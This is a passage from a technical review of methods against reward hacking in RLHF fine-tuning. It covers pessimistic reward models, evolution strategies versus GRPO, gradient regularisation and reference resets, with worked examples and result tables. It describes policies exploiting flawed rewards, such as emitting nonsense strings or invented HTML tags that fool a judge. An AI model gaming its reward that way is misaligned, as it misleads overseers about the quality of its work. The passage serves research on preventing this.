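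In 2023 experiments by Coste and colleagues, taking the lowest of five reward models' scores prevented over-optimisation in a case where averaging them did not. Later that year, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reported in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Models from separate pretraining runs worked better together than models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, presumably because they shared fewer errors. But policies still exploited the errors that all the models shared.

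Evolutionary computation has used uncertainty in the opposite way. Jin describes a method that adjusts the model's predictions with a confidence interval so that the search favours unexplored regions. This improved performance, especially on functions with many optima. Favouring uncertain candidates makes sense when a true evaluation follows, because an overrated candidate uses up one evaluation and the result improves the model. In RLHF with a fixed set of comparisons, nothing corrects an overrated response, so caution is better.

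### Pessimistic reward models

Five models are only a small sample of all the reward functions that would fit the same comparisons. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* searches this larger set for a function that is unfavourable to the policy. Its method, PET, fine-tunes an ordinary reward model to minimise

(average score of best-of-n responses − average score of reference responses) + β × prediction loss on the human comparisons.

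Here β is a weight, unrelated to Gao's coefficient. At each step, the current reward model picks the best of n responses to each prompt, and the first term lowers their scores relative to those of the reference policy's responses. The second term counteracts this where human comparisons support the high scores. Scores therefore fall most for responses that the model rates highly without much evidence.

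The experiments trained one-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. PET used n = 64, and another language model judged the summaries against human-written ones. The table compares PPO with the ordinary and the pessimistic reward model:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL from the reference policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
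| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Before this training, the policy won 25.6% of comparisons. The best result came from the pessimistic model without a penalty, and was only 0.6 points above ordinary PPO with a penalty. The unpenalised runs stopped at different KL distances, so the summarisation results do not show how the two reward models compare at equal KL. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, the margin was larger, at 98.3% of the maximum score against 91.8%.

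Given enough comparisons, the best-of-n policy that PET finds provably does nearly as well as any other best-of-n policy that the data cover. The proof assumes that people's choices follow the true reward through the Bradley–Terry model. If raters consistently favour long answers, every reward function that fits their choices will score long answers too highly, and using the most pessimistic of these functions will not remove the error.

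Other recent methods also constrain the policy where data are sparse. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, 2025) build pessimism into policy optimisation, and Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) steer the policy away from responses that the data do not cover.

### An SNR rule based on disagreement

LRA-CMA-ES estimates noise from the variation between successive updates. A similar rule might use the variation between reward models and slow down where they disagree. A simple test is to adapt the worked example, keeping the true optimum at 1 but using five proxies with optima at 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, and ignoring sampling noise.

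For a proxy with its optimum at c, the proposed move from mean m is c − m. The five proposed moves average 3 − m, and their sample variance is 0.625 for every m. The SNR is therefore (3 − m)²/0.625, and the LRA-CMA-ES rule sets η to SNR/1.4, capped at 1.

| Mean m | True loss | SNR | Learning rate under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 14.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 6.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.125 | 0.4 | 0.29 |
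| 2.9 | 1.805 | 0.016 | 0.011 |

At the true optimum, the SNR is 6.4 and the rule allows the maximum learning rate. All five proxies have their optimum too far to the right, so they all move the search further right, and the rule counts their shared error as signal.

More varied proxies would not solve the problem. With optima at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, one proxy is exactly right, but the SNR at the true optimum is still 1.6 and the learning rate still 1. The SNR reaches zero only where the average proposal is zero, which is at 3 in both cases. Using a randomly chosen proxy for each update would turn each proxy's specific error into random error, which a low learning rate would average out. But the search would again settle around 3, as if it had averaged the five scores from the beginning.

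Taking the lowest score uses the same disagreement more effectively. If each proxy's score is its improvement over the starting point, cm − ½m², the proxy with the smallest c gives the lowest score for any positive m. With the first five proxies, the search then stops at 2 instead of 3, and the true loss is 0.5 instead of 2. This removes the error on which the proxies differ, but the error they share still leaves the true loss no lower than at the start. With optima from 1 to 5, the search would stop exactly at the true optimum.

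This caution hurts the search when the proxies are right on average. If their optima were at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, averaging the scores would take the search to the true optimum at 1, while taking the lowest score would keep it at 0.

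## Evolution strategies and GRPO compared in fine-tuning language models

Changing the search method is an alternative to changing the reward scores by retraining the reward model or adding more reward models. In one direct comparison, an evolution strategy exploited a flawed reward less than GRPO did, probably because it averages the reward over many slightly different language models. However, the experiment did not separate this effect from the effect of search speed.

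### Searching with 30 noisy copies

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They released a first version of the paper in September 2025 and a revision in February 2026. Each update of the weights θ has four steps:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add random noise σεᵢ to the weights of copy i, where εᵢ contains an independent standard normal number for every weight.
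2. Have each copy answer the training prompts, always choosing the most probable next token, and score the answers.
3. Standardise the 30 rewards, as GRPO does within a group of responses, which gives zᵢ.
4. Set new θ = θ + α × (1/30) Σ zᵢεᵢ.

The weights move towards the noise added to copies that scored above average and away from the noise added to the others. The noise width σ corresponds to the step size in CMA-ES. The method is much simpler than CMA-ES because it has no covariance matrix and keeps both σ and the learning rate α fixed during training, so it does not slow down when its updates are noisy.

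### The conciseness test

To compare the side effects of the two methods, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers. The reward was

R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|.

This formula has a fixed error because it ignores whether the answer is right. For "What is the capital of France?", any five-character answer gets the same reward as "Paris".

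The training set had only two prompts, one asking for 3 + 5 and one asking whether penguins can fly. The test set had eight. GRPO generated 30 responses per prompt, to match the 30 copies. Each setting had four runs of 1,000 updates. With a KL coefficient of 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Larger coefficients prevented this. The evolution strategy produced no such strings, even without a KL penalty.

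The first version of the paper gives these averages and standard deviations, with rewards on a scale where the best models come close to 1:

| Method | KL coefficient | Noise width σ | Reward | KL from the starting model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | – | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 |
| GRPO | 0.01 | – | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | – | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 |
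| GRPO | 0.0464 | – | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 |
| Evolution strategy | None | 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 |
| Evolution strategy | None | 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 |

The first two rows leave out the runs that produced nonsense, so they make GRPO look more reliable than it was. The table also omits settings with an average reward below 0.85.

At nearly equal reward, the evolution strategy's KL divergence from the starting model was about half of GRPO's (0.813 nats against 1.591). With four runs each, this difference is a little under two standard errors. The evidence for a lower KL is stronger at σ = 0.001, where the reward was slightly lower.

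### How averaging over weights could block exploits

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the difference arises partly because GRPO samples at random at every token, which gives it many chances to find an exploit by chance. The evolution strategy draws noise only once for each copy of the model, which then answers without further randomness.

Second, the evolution strategy improves the average reward of a distribution of models around θ. A model that exploits the reward contributes little to this average if its neighbours score badly. The first version of the paper describes this smoothing of a jagged reward as a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence. The revision states more firmly that optimising a distribution of models is the main reason.

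A small calculation shows which exploits such averaging could remove. Suppose an exploit adds a bump to the reward, shaped like a Gaussian of width w in k directions of weight space and constant in all others. Averaging over noise of width σ leaves this fraction of the bump's height:

(w²/(w² + σ²))^(k/2).

| Width of the exploit | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.71 | 0.03 | Practically 0 |
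| 10σ | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.007 |
| 100σ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

This is the same averaging that removed short ripples in the one-dimensional example, but over many weights. It suppresses exploits that depend on many weights having nearly exact values, such as, perhaps, producing a nonsense string of the right length. It would also suppress good behaviour that depended on exact weights. A general tendency to write longer answers probably survives small changes to the weights, so averaging would leave it in place.

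The noise is tiny in each direction, so its total size depends on the number of directions. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) used noise with σ = 0.0015 on a model with about 4 billion weights. Each perturbed copy therefore lies about 95 units from the unperturbed weights, while GRPO moved the weights by only 1.00 over its whole training on the first task. But along any single direction, including the one GRPO took, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0015. It could remove an exploit on GRPO's path only if random changes in the other directions broke the exploit.

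### Width, speed and decoding

The conciseness test does not separate the effect of the sampling width σ from that of the learning rate α, because Qiu and colleagues always set α to half of σ. Raising σ by 50% therefore also made every update 50% longer. Since KL divergence grows with the square of distance, longer updates alone would multiply it by about 2.25. The measured KL rose about threefold, from 0.274 to 0.813 nats.

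GRPO's learning rate was varied separately, from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶. Reward and KL both rose with the rate. At the two lowest rates, rewards stayed close to those of the untrained model. The average reward exceeded 0.85 only at the highest rate. At that rate, GRPO sometimes produced nonsense with a KL coefficient of 0 or 0.01, but not with 0.0167 or 0.0464. So, at least within the length of these runs, a low learning rate prevented the exploit by keeping GRPO from learning much.

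The evolution strategy reached the same reward as GRPO with a lower KL divergence, which suggests that it took a different path. Slowness is unlikely to explain this result in the same way, because covering less of GRPO's path would have led to a lower reward.

The way the methods generate responses could also matter. GRPO can sample an improbable string of symbols, reward it and make it more likely. The evolution strategy can reward a string only if the noise makes it the most probable answer of a perturbed copy of the model. This difference would remain even if the noise were too narrow to smooth the reward.

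Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, warn that too small a σ may overfit the observed rewards, while too large a σ can make training collapse. This fits the explanation based on width, but it is guidance on choosing σ, not a measurement of reward hacking. To separate the causes, an experimenter would need to vary σ with α fixed, vary α with σ fixed, and compare answer quality at equal reward or equal KL.

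### Random drift in the weights

A fixed learning rate has a clear cost in this method. Because the rewards are standardised, an update is about equally long whether the differences between copies are meaningful or accidental. Hoy and colleagues show that, in directions that hardly affect the reward, the weights follow a random walk. With d weights, N copies and T updates, its squared length is

α²dT/N.

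They trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in turn, with 100 updates per task, α = 0.00075 and N = 30. Setting d to 4 billion in the formula gives almost exactly the distances they measured:

| After training on | Distance by the formula | Measured, evolution strategy | Measured, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 87 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 122 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 150 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
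| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 173 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

Nearly all of the movement is therefore random. The average, useful part of an update can be no longer than α, because the standardised rewards can at most correlate perfectly with the noise in one direction. Over the first 100 updates, that part adds up to at most 0.075 units out of the 87. Yet accuracy on Countdown rose from 20.5% to 75.1%, slightly above GRPO's 74.5%.

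This drift is random error, so a lower learning rate or more copies should reduce it for the same amount of useful movement, as in CMA-ES. In experiments by Ba and colleagues on a model with half a billion parameters, the average reward fell from 0.478 to 0.442 between updates 100 and 300 with eight copies, but rose from 0.509 to 0.529 with 64 copies.

However, the LRA-CMA-ES rule would not transfer directly. By the same argument, the SNR of an update is at most N/d, or 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ for the model in the table. The rule would set the learning rate to about 5 × 10⁻⁹ and spread one full update over nearly 200 million rounds. The rate would be this low because of noise in billions of directions, most of which barely affect the model's answers. A usable version would have to measure the noise in the model's behaviour instead, or search far fewer directions.

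### Accuracy and forgetting in later tests

Later tests gave conflicting results on whether the evolution strategy learns better than GRPO and whether its drift damages other abilities. Qiu and colleagues found that it outperformed GRPO on Countdown for all seven models they tried, but part of that lead depended on how GRPO was implemented. For the smallest model, the first version of their paper reported 14.4% for the evolution strategy and at most 0.5% for GRPO. The revision added another implementation of GRPO, which reached 13.0%.

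Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, reused the evolution-strategy code with a different GRPO library. GRPO did better in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by three or four percentage points. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 Countdown examples and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. The evolution strategy had almost finished learning Countdown after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value, whereas it stayed stable with GRPO. The comparison favoured GRPO in one respect, because only GRPO had a KL penalty.

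Hoy and colleagues removed that penalty, and their results were more mixed. Over the four tasks, accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On IFEval, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

The evolution strategy also changed the model's behaviour on tasks it was not being trained on. During the mathematics stage, the model's answers to chemistry questions moved by 0.62 nats under the evolution strategy and 0.01 under GRPO. After training on Countdown alone, however, KL on that task was lower with the evolution strategy (0.21 nats) than with GRPO (0.38). The low KL that Qiu and colleagues measured on short answers may therefore not hold for other prompts, although off-task drift varied greatly between random seeds.

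With 300 evolution-strategy updates per task instead of 100, the model scored higher on each task when trained on it alone, but lost much more of its earlier skills when trained on the tasks in sequence.

Ba and colleagues dispute that weight drift itself causes forgetting. Across four models, the evolution strategy moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, yet the models mostly kept their performance on other tasks. When the researchers undid the smallest 78% to 93% of the weight changes, accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly stable, so most individual changes were not needed for learning. The remaining large changes still left the models at 61% to 86% of their original distance from the starting weights. Ba and colleagues attribute the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues saw to overfitting on a small training set.

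The experiments differ in training data, models and number of updates, so they do not establish what causes the forgetting. None tests whether a lower learning rate would prevent it for the same improvement on the task.

### CMA-ES with a learned reward model

All these experiments used formulas or checkable answers as rewards. *ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to RLHF because some of its rewards came from learned reward models, and it also used CMA-ES itself. It first fine-tunes the language model with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights. CMA-ES then adjusts only the singular values of those matrices, which scale the matrices' fixed directions. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this leaves about 1,800 numbers to optimise.

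In the first test with a learned reward model, Korotyshova and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated assistant responses. They compared CMA-ES with GRPO applied to the LoRA matrices:

| Measure | Before this training | CMA-ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the responses | 0.642 | 0.735 | 1.973 |
| Increase in average response length | – | 19% | 15% |
| Relative change in the LoRA weights | – | 2.403 | 4.233 |

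CMA-ES stayed closer than GRPO to the starting policy in entropy and weights, but its responses lengthened slightly more. If the reward model overrated long answers, CMA-ES was still affected by that error. The experiment did not measure true reward, so the extra length may also have been useful.

The second test used Mistral-7B and a reward model for helpfulness and safety. CMA-ES reached a higher proxy reward than GRPO. GPT-4o, which was not used in training, then compared the two methods' responses to new prompts. Each method won 12% of the comparisons, and the other 76% were ties. The additional proxy reward therefore brought no visible gain in quality. CMA-ES may have mildly over-optimised the reward model, or GPT-4o may have been unable to detect small improvements. Plotting true reward against KL for each method would distinguish these explanations.

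## Gradient regularisation and reference resets

Two policies can have the same proxy reward but different true rewards, depending on how training changed them. Gradient regularisation tries to influence those changes by penalising policies whose proxy reward would change sharply if their weights changed slightly, since such policies may be exploiting an error in the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues brought the method to language-model training in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It beat a KL penalty in most of their experiments, and did so at a higher learning rate. It does not protect against exploits whose proxy reward stays high when the weights change slightly.

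### Why sharp peaks in proxy reward are suspicious

Suppose two answers are so similar that their true rewards can differ by at most 0.5. If their proxy rewards differ by more than 3, the proxy must be wrong about the difference.

Ackermann and colleagues turn this into a bound on the reward model's accuracy. They measure accuracy by the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of responses from the current policy, which is lower when the reward model predicts preferences better. Suppose a share P of pairs are similar responses whose proxy rewards differ by more than K, although their true rewards can differ by at most D. Then the loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

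2(s(K) − s(D))² × P, with s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

With K = 3, D = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.022. This minimum is small compared with the loss of 0.69 from guessing, though the actual excess may be larger.

A small change in the policy's weights changes its responses slightly. If no such change lowers the average proxy reward much, few of the responses can lie next to a sharp drop in that reward. A preference for flat regions therefore favours policies that still score well when their weights change slightly, as does averaging over perturbed models in evolution strategies.

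The proof assumes that responses are continuous and follow a Gaussian distribution. Text is discrete, and changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong, so true reward may not vary smoothly. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge both problems, so the support for the method comes mainly from their experiments.

### The penalty and the update

Let J(φ) be the average proxy reward of a policy with weights φ. Gradient regularisation maximises

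J(φ) − γ‖∇J(φ)‖²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The exact gradient of the penalty involves second derivatives, which are expensive for a large network. Ackermann and colleagues use a finite-difference approximation from *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (2022):

1. Calculate the gradient g₁ of the loss −J at the current weights.
2. Move the weights temporarily to φ + εg₁, a small step towards lower reward, and calculate the gradient g₂ there.
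3. Return to φ and update the weights using g₁ + (γ/ε)(g₂ − g₁).

γ absorbs the factor of 2 from differentiating the square. When γ equals ε, as in the mathematics experiments below, the update uses only g₂. Both gradients use the same sampled responses. In one set of experiments, the extra calculation lengthened a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

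A one-dimensional example shows which exploits the penalty can block. Suppose an exploit adds a Gaussian bump of height 1 and width w to the proxy reward. The penalty multiplies the uphill slope J′ by 1 − γJ″. On the outer part of the bump, the slope gets steeper towards the peak, so J″ is positive and the penalty slows the climb. The effect is strongest at a distance of 1.73w from the peak. With γ = 0.01, the multiplier there is:

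| Width of the bump | Multiplier on the slope |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.996 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | −0.79 |

The policy climbs the wide bump almost normally, but the penalty pushes it back from the narrowest one. Within w of the peak, J″ is negative, so the multiplier exceeds 1 and the policy climbs faster than without the penalty. The penalty can therefore keep a policy away from a sharp peak but cannot move it off once it is there.

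*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a related idea to diffusion models, flattening the reward by perturbing both inputs and parameters.

### Results with reward models, rules and judges

For RLHF, Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and later compared the policy's responses with reference responses. The table gives the policy's win rates:

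| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularisation, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Each run was stopped early according to its win rate during training, so a method that only slowed the policy along the same path should reach about the same win rate as the others. Gradient regularisation reached higher win rates, which suggests that it changed the path. It also worked best at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the highest of the three tried, while the other methods used 3 × 10⁻⁶.

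At 1.5 billion parameters, the whole process was repeated with two more starting policies and reward models. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty all three times, by 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points. GPT-4.1 Nano provided both the training preferences and the final verdicts, so these results could not reveal exploitation of its biases.

The second set of experiments used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. One reward came from fixed rules that checked the answer and its format. The other replaced the correctness check with a score from a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which could see the right answer. The table shows true accuracy on test problems:

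| Method | Rules, 0.5 billion | Rules, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularisation, policies learned to add extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, which the judge scored highly. The gradient norm rose as this began. An exploit that depends on such odd formatting is consistent with a sharp peak.

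Under the rule-based reward, a response could earn up to 3 points for format and only 2 for correctness. Gradient regularisation made policies slightly worse at following the format but better at finding the answer.

The figures for the smaller model are averages over three runs, and its gains are large compared with the variation between runs. The comparison with the KL penalty is less thorough on GSM8K than on AlpacaFarm, because Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength of either penalty for GSM8K.

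### Moving the reference policy during training

Reference resets make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty at regular intervals, here usually every 200 updates. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves within each interval, but not how far it moves in total.

In theory, resets should be equivalent to a weaker KL penalty. As with repeated MORE updates, k intervals with a KL coefficient of β have the same optimal policy as a single run with a coefficient of β/k. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They compared a run that used resets and a coefficient of 0.3 to one that used no resets and a coefficient of 0.06. After 1,200 updates the proxy rewards were similar, as the theory predicts, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets.

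Resets also raised the rate at which the gold model preferred the policy's summaries to reference summaries, except for one model:

| Model | Before RLHF | GRPO with fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

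For the smaller Pythia model, lowering the KL coefficient, whether from the start or in steps, did not work as well as resetting the reference. A fixed KL penalty may act like early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found, but moving the reference evidently has a further effect.

On AlpacaFarm, resets did slightly better than a fixed reference at 0.5 billion parameters but worse at 3 billion. On summaries, the best win rate for explicit gradient regularisation in single runs with the smaller Pythia model was 58.4%, below the 62.2% for a fixed KL penalty. Small changes to the method, such as perturbing every layer or sampling new responses for g₂, lowered this to about 49%. The training lengths may have differed from those in the table, so this is only a rough comparison.

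To explain why resets help, Ackermann and colleagues tracked one run of the smaller Pythia model. After each reset, the proxy reward climbed and the gradient norm jumped. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm fell, and so did the reward model's loss on the policy's responses. Sharpness, which they measured as the largest drop in reward under 32 random changes to the weights, also fell. They conclude that continuing to train after the reward levels off moves the policy to a flatter region, where the reward model is more accurate. Longer intervals between resets generally gave better results, which fits this explanation.

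But these curves show only that the three quantities fell together. The gradient shrinks whenever training approaches an optimum, sharp or flat, so a falling gradient norm is weak evidence that training tends toward flat regions.

### How a finite learning rate can favour flat regions

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the effect of resets to a bias in ordinary gradient descent, which Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, derived mathematically. Gradient descent takes finite steps, so it does not exactly follow the continuous downhill path of its loss E. To a closer approximation, it follows the path of

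E + (η/4)‖∇E‖²,

where η is the learning rate. For example, take E = ½x² and η = 0.2. One step from x = 1 leads to 0.8. Following the continuous path of E for a time of 0.2 leads to 0.819, while the path of the modified loss leads to 0.803.

The extra term has the same form as gradient regularisation, and its strength is proportional to the learning rate. In experiments by Barrett and Dherin, image classifiers trained at higher learning rates ended in flatter regions and were more accurate on test images. Adding an explicit gradient penalty also improved one classifier's test accuracy by more than 12%. The penalty result supports flatness as a cause of the better accuracy, because higher learning rates could have helped in other ways.

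For RLHF, this suggests that lowering the learning rate could weaken a bias that steers the policy away from sharp exploits. This is an inference, since Barrett and Dherin did not study learned rewards. The effect may also be small, because runs at different learning rates followed almost the same path in the verifier simulations by Moya and colleagues.

The bias can even reverse with Adam, the optimiser in Ackermann's experiments. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, show that the extra term is then approximately

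(η/2) × [(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) − (1 + β₂)/(1 − β₂)] × ‖∇E‖₁.

‖∇E‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. β₁ and β₂ control how much weight Adam's running averages give to past gradients and past squared gradients, respectively. Ackermann and colleagues used the common values 0.9 and 0.999, which make the bracket 19 − 1,999 = −1,980. The negative sign means Adam is biased towards steeper regions, so lowering the learning rate would weaken a harmful bias rather than a useful one.

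This formula assumes that every update uses all the data, whereas policy updates use small random samples. It also omits terms that fade during training but may still matter in runs of 500 to 1,000 updates. The bias's direction in RLHF and its role in explaining resets are therefore uncertain. Explicit gradient regularisation does not depend on this bias.

### Evidence about the learning rate alone

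Ackermann and colleagues also compared a KL penalty (β = 0.1) with gradient regularisation (γ = 0.03) at different learning rates when training the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on AlpacaFarm. They did no runs without regularisation, so the sweep cannot show whether the learning rate alone affects reward hacking.

Çağatan and Akgün included runs without regularisation. Their smallest model was stable only at the lower learning rate, and setting the entropy bonus to zero made little difference. If high learning rates biased training towards flat regions, the higher rate should have been more stable, but the runs at the lower rate probably also covered less distance.

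Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) give cleaner evidence in *Wrong the Same Way*. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems, using Adam and exact gradients, which removed sampling noise. In one condition, the verifier also accepted the same wrong answer to every problem. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong, averaged over problems. After 400 updates, the share was 16% at a learning rate of 0.001 and about 73% at 0.003.

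Both learning rates brought the proxy reward close to its maximum, so the faster runs had not climbed further. The learning rate changed which accepted answers the policy ended up giving. A lower rate can therefore change the outcome as well as delay it, and can lead to a better result if large steps take the policy off the path that small steps would follow. The direction of the effect agrees with the formula for Adam, but Li and colleagues did not test that explanation. At the lower rate, final shares ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs.

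The same experiment shows that KL penalties can reduce accuracy. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training without a penalty made these answers rarer and reached 98% accuracy. A KL coefficient of 0.3 preserved the starting policy's mix of right and wrong accepted answers, and accuracy reached only 82%.

### Flat regions with the wrong answer

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, tested gradient regularisation on mathematics problems that contained an exploitable loophole. They measured true reward with the loophole removed:

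| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Trusted-direction projection | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |

Gradient regularisation delayed the collapse but barely raised the peak, much as a limit on speed would. It might have done better with a different penalty strength, but the loophole may also have been easy to exploit in a way that survived small changes to the weights. Deng, Huang and colleagues propose the third method, which trains briefly on clean examples and then restricts later updates to the main directions in which that training changed the weights. Its success therefore depends on information from outside the flawed reward.

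Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers errors at sharp peaks and does not rule out flat regions where the proxy is wrong. They saw no such case in their experiments, but warn that in such a region the penalty could cause reward hacking and the gradient norm would be a misleading warning sign.

The earlier worked example, with a true optimum at 1 and a proxy optimum at 3, has an error of this kind. The proxy loss is ½(m − 3)², and the gradient penalty adds (γ/2)(m − 3)², which is also lowest at 3, so the search still settles there, slightly sooner. The gradient norm shrinks throughout, so it cannot be used to detect when the search passes the true optimum.
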